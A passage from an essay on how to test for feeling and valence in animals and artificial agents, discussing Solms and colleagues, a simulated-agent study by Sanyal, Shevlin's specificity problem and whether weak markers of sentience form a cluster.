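Solms and colleagues concede the point with a similar example. They imagine a "zombie", an agent without feelings, whose faulty sensor registers cocaine as nutritious. It would pass the place-preference test, though it would soon run out of fuel. They conclude that we can't learn anything concrete from a pass alone about whether an agent has subjective experience, and that researchers must examine the mechanism instead. The test then contributes little to deciding which agents feel. They also say that an agent might feel something in a much simpler situation, when something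 pushes it away from its preferred state and it has to infer its condition under uncertainty.

They think the mechanism that matters is the agent's changing confidence that its needs are being met. The agent's picture of its own body can be wrong, and they think this gap between the picture and the body gives the agent a point of view. But a thermostat in direct sunlight also registers the wrong room temperature, and no other part of it has access to the right one.

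Adding uncertainty does not take much machinery either. Suppose a heating controller has two thermometers, one reading 19°C with a typical error of 1 degree and the other 22°C with a typical error of 2 degrees. The standard way of combining them gives the more accurate thermometer four times the weight:

(4 × 19 + 1 × 22) ÷ 5 = 19.6°C

The controller could also calculate the uncertainty of this estimate and wait for another reading if it was too high. Solms and colleagues would reply that their agent also has several distinct needs and must decide which comes first. A greenhouse controller that manages temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide could do that too. These examples show that a proposed mechanism can be as liberal as a behavioural test, though they do not prove that Solms and colleagues' agent feels nothing.

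Solms and colleagues, however, fairly object that anyone who dismisses the agent's behaviour as merely a hijacked reward signal could say the same of human addiction. If understanding a mechanism ruled out feeling, it would rule out human feeling too. They therefore want researchers to agree on what would count as evidence before seeing the result, so that nobody can change the standard afterwards.

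*ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal 2026) reports measurements from agents of this general kind, based on the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's theory that sentience arises when a reaction to a stimulus feeds back on and sustains itself. It compares three versions, none of which learns, in small simulated worlds. The basic agent reacts and plans a few steps ahead. The second adds a feedback loop, so that an internal signal outlasts its stimulus. The third also has a number for its bodily reserves, which harmful stimuli deplete and pleasant scenery replenishes. From that number it calculates a "valence" that increases the score of the actions it considers.

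| Test | Basic agent | With feedback loop | With feedback loop and "valence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in preference for a scenic route when the other route was the familiar one | 7 percentage points | 7 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Steps of planned caution after touching a hazard | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Loss of the lasting internal signal when Sanyal disabled the loop | None | 20.3% | 27.9% |

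The second test is the closest to a test of pain. Sanyal made the agent touch a hazard once, removed the hazard, then held the agent in a safe place and recorded what it planned to do over the next 200 steps. The third version planned cautious turns for about 90 steps on average, though the uncertainty was large (52 to 128). In a separate test of exploration without rewards, it stopped 31.4 times in 200 steps to look around, compared with about once for the basic agent.

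The scenic-route result is weaker. Sanyal designed this test to distinguish a stable preference for scenery from an attraction to novelty, and he describes the first two agents as sensitive to novelty. But the 95% interval for their 7-point change runs from −2 to 16, so they may not have responded to novelty. The third agent's preference was stable, but Sanyal does not take this to show that it likes scenery for its own sake. Scenery replenishes the agent's reserves, and the agent scores actions partly by their effect on those reserves.

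The hazard test is more informative because it separates a lasting signal from lasting caution. The internal trace of the hazard was stronger in the second version than in the third, yet only the third remained cautious. A state can therefore persist without affecting plans if the designer has not connected it to the choice of action. Sanyal accepts that disabling the loop was partly a circular test, since he had built the loop to make the signal persist. He does not claim that any of the agents is conscious, and warns against attributing consciousness to machines on behavioural evidence alone.

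If such agents really feel nothing, they show that these behaviours are not sufficient for feeling. They do much less to undermine the same behaviours as evidence of feeling in animals. Dung points out that a clever enough engineer could design a machine to pass almost any test of consciousness, but that possibility does not show that most of the things that pass feel nothing. Nobody designed the hermit crab to pass a test for pain, and it shares some evolutionary history with creatures that do feel.

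The review *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* uses artificial systems more cautiously, without presuming that they are unconscious. If a program can perform some function, biologists have an alternative explanation to test in an animal, and they can look for results that distinguish the explanations.

The agent that Solms and colleagues describe could be tested in the same way. They say that an agent with no felt uncertainty would detect the missing nutrition and leave the "cocaine" location immediately, while theirs would leave only when its unmet needs became strong enough. Researchers could run both, then disable the part that tracks confidence. If the predicted difference disappeared, they would have shown that this part produces the behaviour. Showing that it also produces feeling would require separate evidence, perhaps from people whose confidence about a bodily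 need changed while the need stayed the same.

### Principled requirements and convenient ones

Appealing to mechanisms raises the question of how closely a system's mechanisms must match those of humans. In *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021), the philosopher Henry Shevlin argues that most scientific theories of consciousness are hard to apply beyond people because other systems are unlikely to have exactly the human architecture. Any theory must therefore specify which details matter, and studies of people do not show how much detail to require.

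Global workspace theory illustrates the problem. In *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, de Weerd (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene as saying both that consciousness is just brain-wide information sharing and that the ability to report is a key feature of a conscious state. The first could apply to many animals, but the second might apply to few besides humans. Studying healthy adults does not reveal which feature matters, because they have both.

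Requiring learning for valence raises the same difficulty. Learning could mean habituation, which the slime mould can do, or conditioning, which the isolated spinal cord can do, or unlimited associative learning, which honeybees may be capable of. Adult mammals can do all three, or nearly all, so we cannot infer from their feelings which kind valence requires. A theorist who wants to include bees but exclude spinal cords can simply choose the most demanding kind.

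It is sometimes reasonable to adjust a theory to fit clear cases. People have to start from examples, and a theory that implied thermostats feel pain would need a strong defense. But whether bacteria, worms and insects have feelings is disputed, so a theorist who designs a requirement to exclude worms cannot then cite it as evidence against feelings in worms. A principled requirement also needs a justification that does not depend on which systems it admits.

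Life, learning and central evaluation each have some independent support as criteria for valence, but that support does not explain why valence should require all three at once. Living things have something at stake, learning links responses to their results, and central evaluation affects the whole animal. The combination might be a useful guide to which creatures have valence without explaining what valence is.

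Researchers could apply such a combination to animals that weren't used to choose it, but they couldn't check the results, as they could in most sciences, because nobody knows whether the candidate animals feel. Brown and Birch mention two possible candidates, leeches and the predatory sea snail *Pleurobranchaea*. In leeches, intermediate levels of the nervous system control a certain choice. *Pleurobranchaea*, like the nematode, adjusts its trade-offs when it is hungry.

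de Weerd replies to Shevlin that theorists need not choose a single level of detail. They can describe a mechanism at several levels, treat each version as a marker, and estimate how much it raises the probability of consciousness. Conditioning might then raise the probability slightly and unlimited associative learning much more, with no sharp boundary between them. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but somebody still has to choose the numbers. De Weerd acknowledges that calibrating them remains a challenge, as does the lack of agreement about which theory to start from.

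Williams doubts that the problem has a single general solution for functional valence. The right level of detail may depend on why someone is asking. An engineer who wants to know whether a panic-like state would make an AI system unreliable in a hospital might need only a rough match with human panic. Someone deciding whether the system can suffer may need a much closer match. This approach works well for functional valence, which researchers can define for their own purposes, but it is less satisfactory for felt valence, because whether a worm is in pain does not seem to depend on anyone's reason for asking.

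### Whether weak markers form a cluster

Another way to avoid an arbitrary boundary is to look for features that tend to occur together. In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, Bayne and Shea consider how to identify consciousness where everyday measures such as verbal reports are hard to apply, as in infants and people with brain damage. They treat consciousness as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not people have defined it correctly. Early chemists recognised gold by its colour, weight and resistance to rust before they knew its atomic structure. Similarly, several imperfect markers might lead researchers to whatever underlies feeling.

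Birch suggests looking for a group of abilities that, on his hypothesis, consciousness makes easier. They include conditioning across a gap in time, reversing what one has learned, and learning that connects different senses. The more of these abilities a species has, the stronger the case that it is conscious. No single ability has to be decisive, so a computer program that imitates one of them is less of a problem for this approach.

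The S.P.U.D. evidence is still awkward for this proposal. Decerebrate guinea pigs showed conditioning across a gap, and decerebrate cats learned a reversal. But these were separate experiments on different species, so they do not show that any one decerebrate animal has the whole group. Mason and Lavery also allow that some forms of conditioning across a gap, in which the subject learns how long the gap lasts, may require awareness.

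The combined strength of several weak markers depends on how independent they are. Suppose a species initially has a 10% chance of being sentient, and each of four markers is twice as likely in sentient species as in others. If the markers are independent within each group, the odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. If all four reflect one underlying ability, such as good memory, they count as one marker, and the odds rise only to 2:9, or 18%. This is why *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* gives more weight to findings that rule out different alternative explanations than to several measures of the same response.

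Correlations between markers help to identify a natural kind if feeling produces all the markers. But if large brains produce them all instead, counting each marker separately exaggerates the evidence.

Brown and Birch also note that nobody yet knows how strongly the ability to make trade-offs correlates, across species, with reversal learning or with conditioning across a gap in time. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tests to many species, including some they expect to fail.

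If five markers were independent and each occurred in half of all species, only 2 species in 32 would be expected to have all five or none. A much larger share would suggest that the markers form a real cluster with a common cause. Related species may share markers because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so the most informative comparisons would be between distant relatives, such as bees, octopuses and rats.

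Even a clear cluster across those groups might reflect general intelligence rather than feeling. The missing experiments on people would test whether the markers weaken together when a reward or harm affects someone who doesn't feel it. If they do, the cluster would be much better evidence of sentience in bees and crabs. If people perform just as well, even a cluster found in every species would reveal little about which ones feel.
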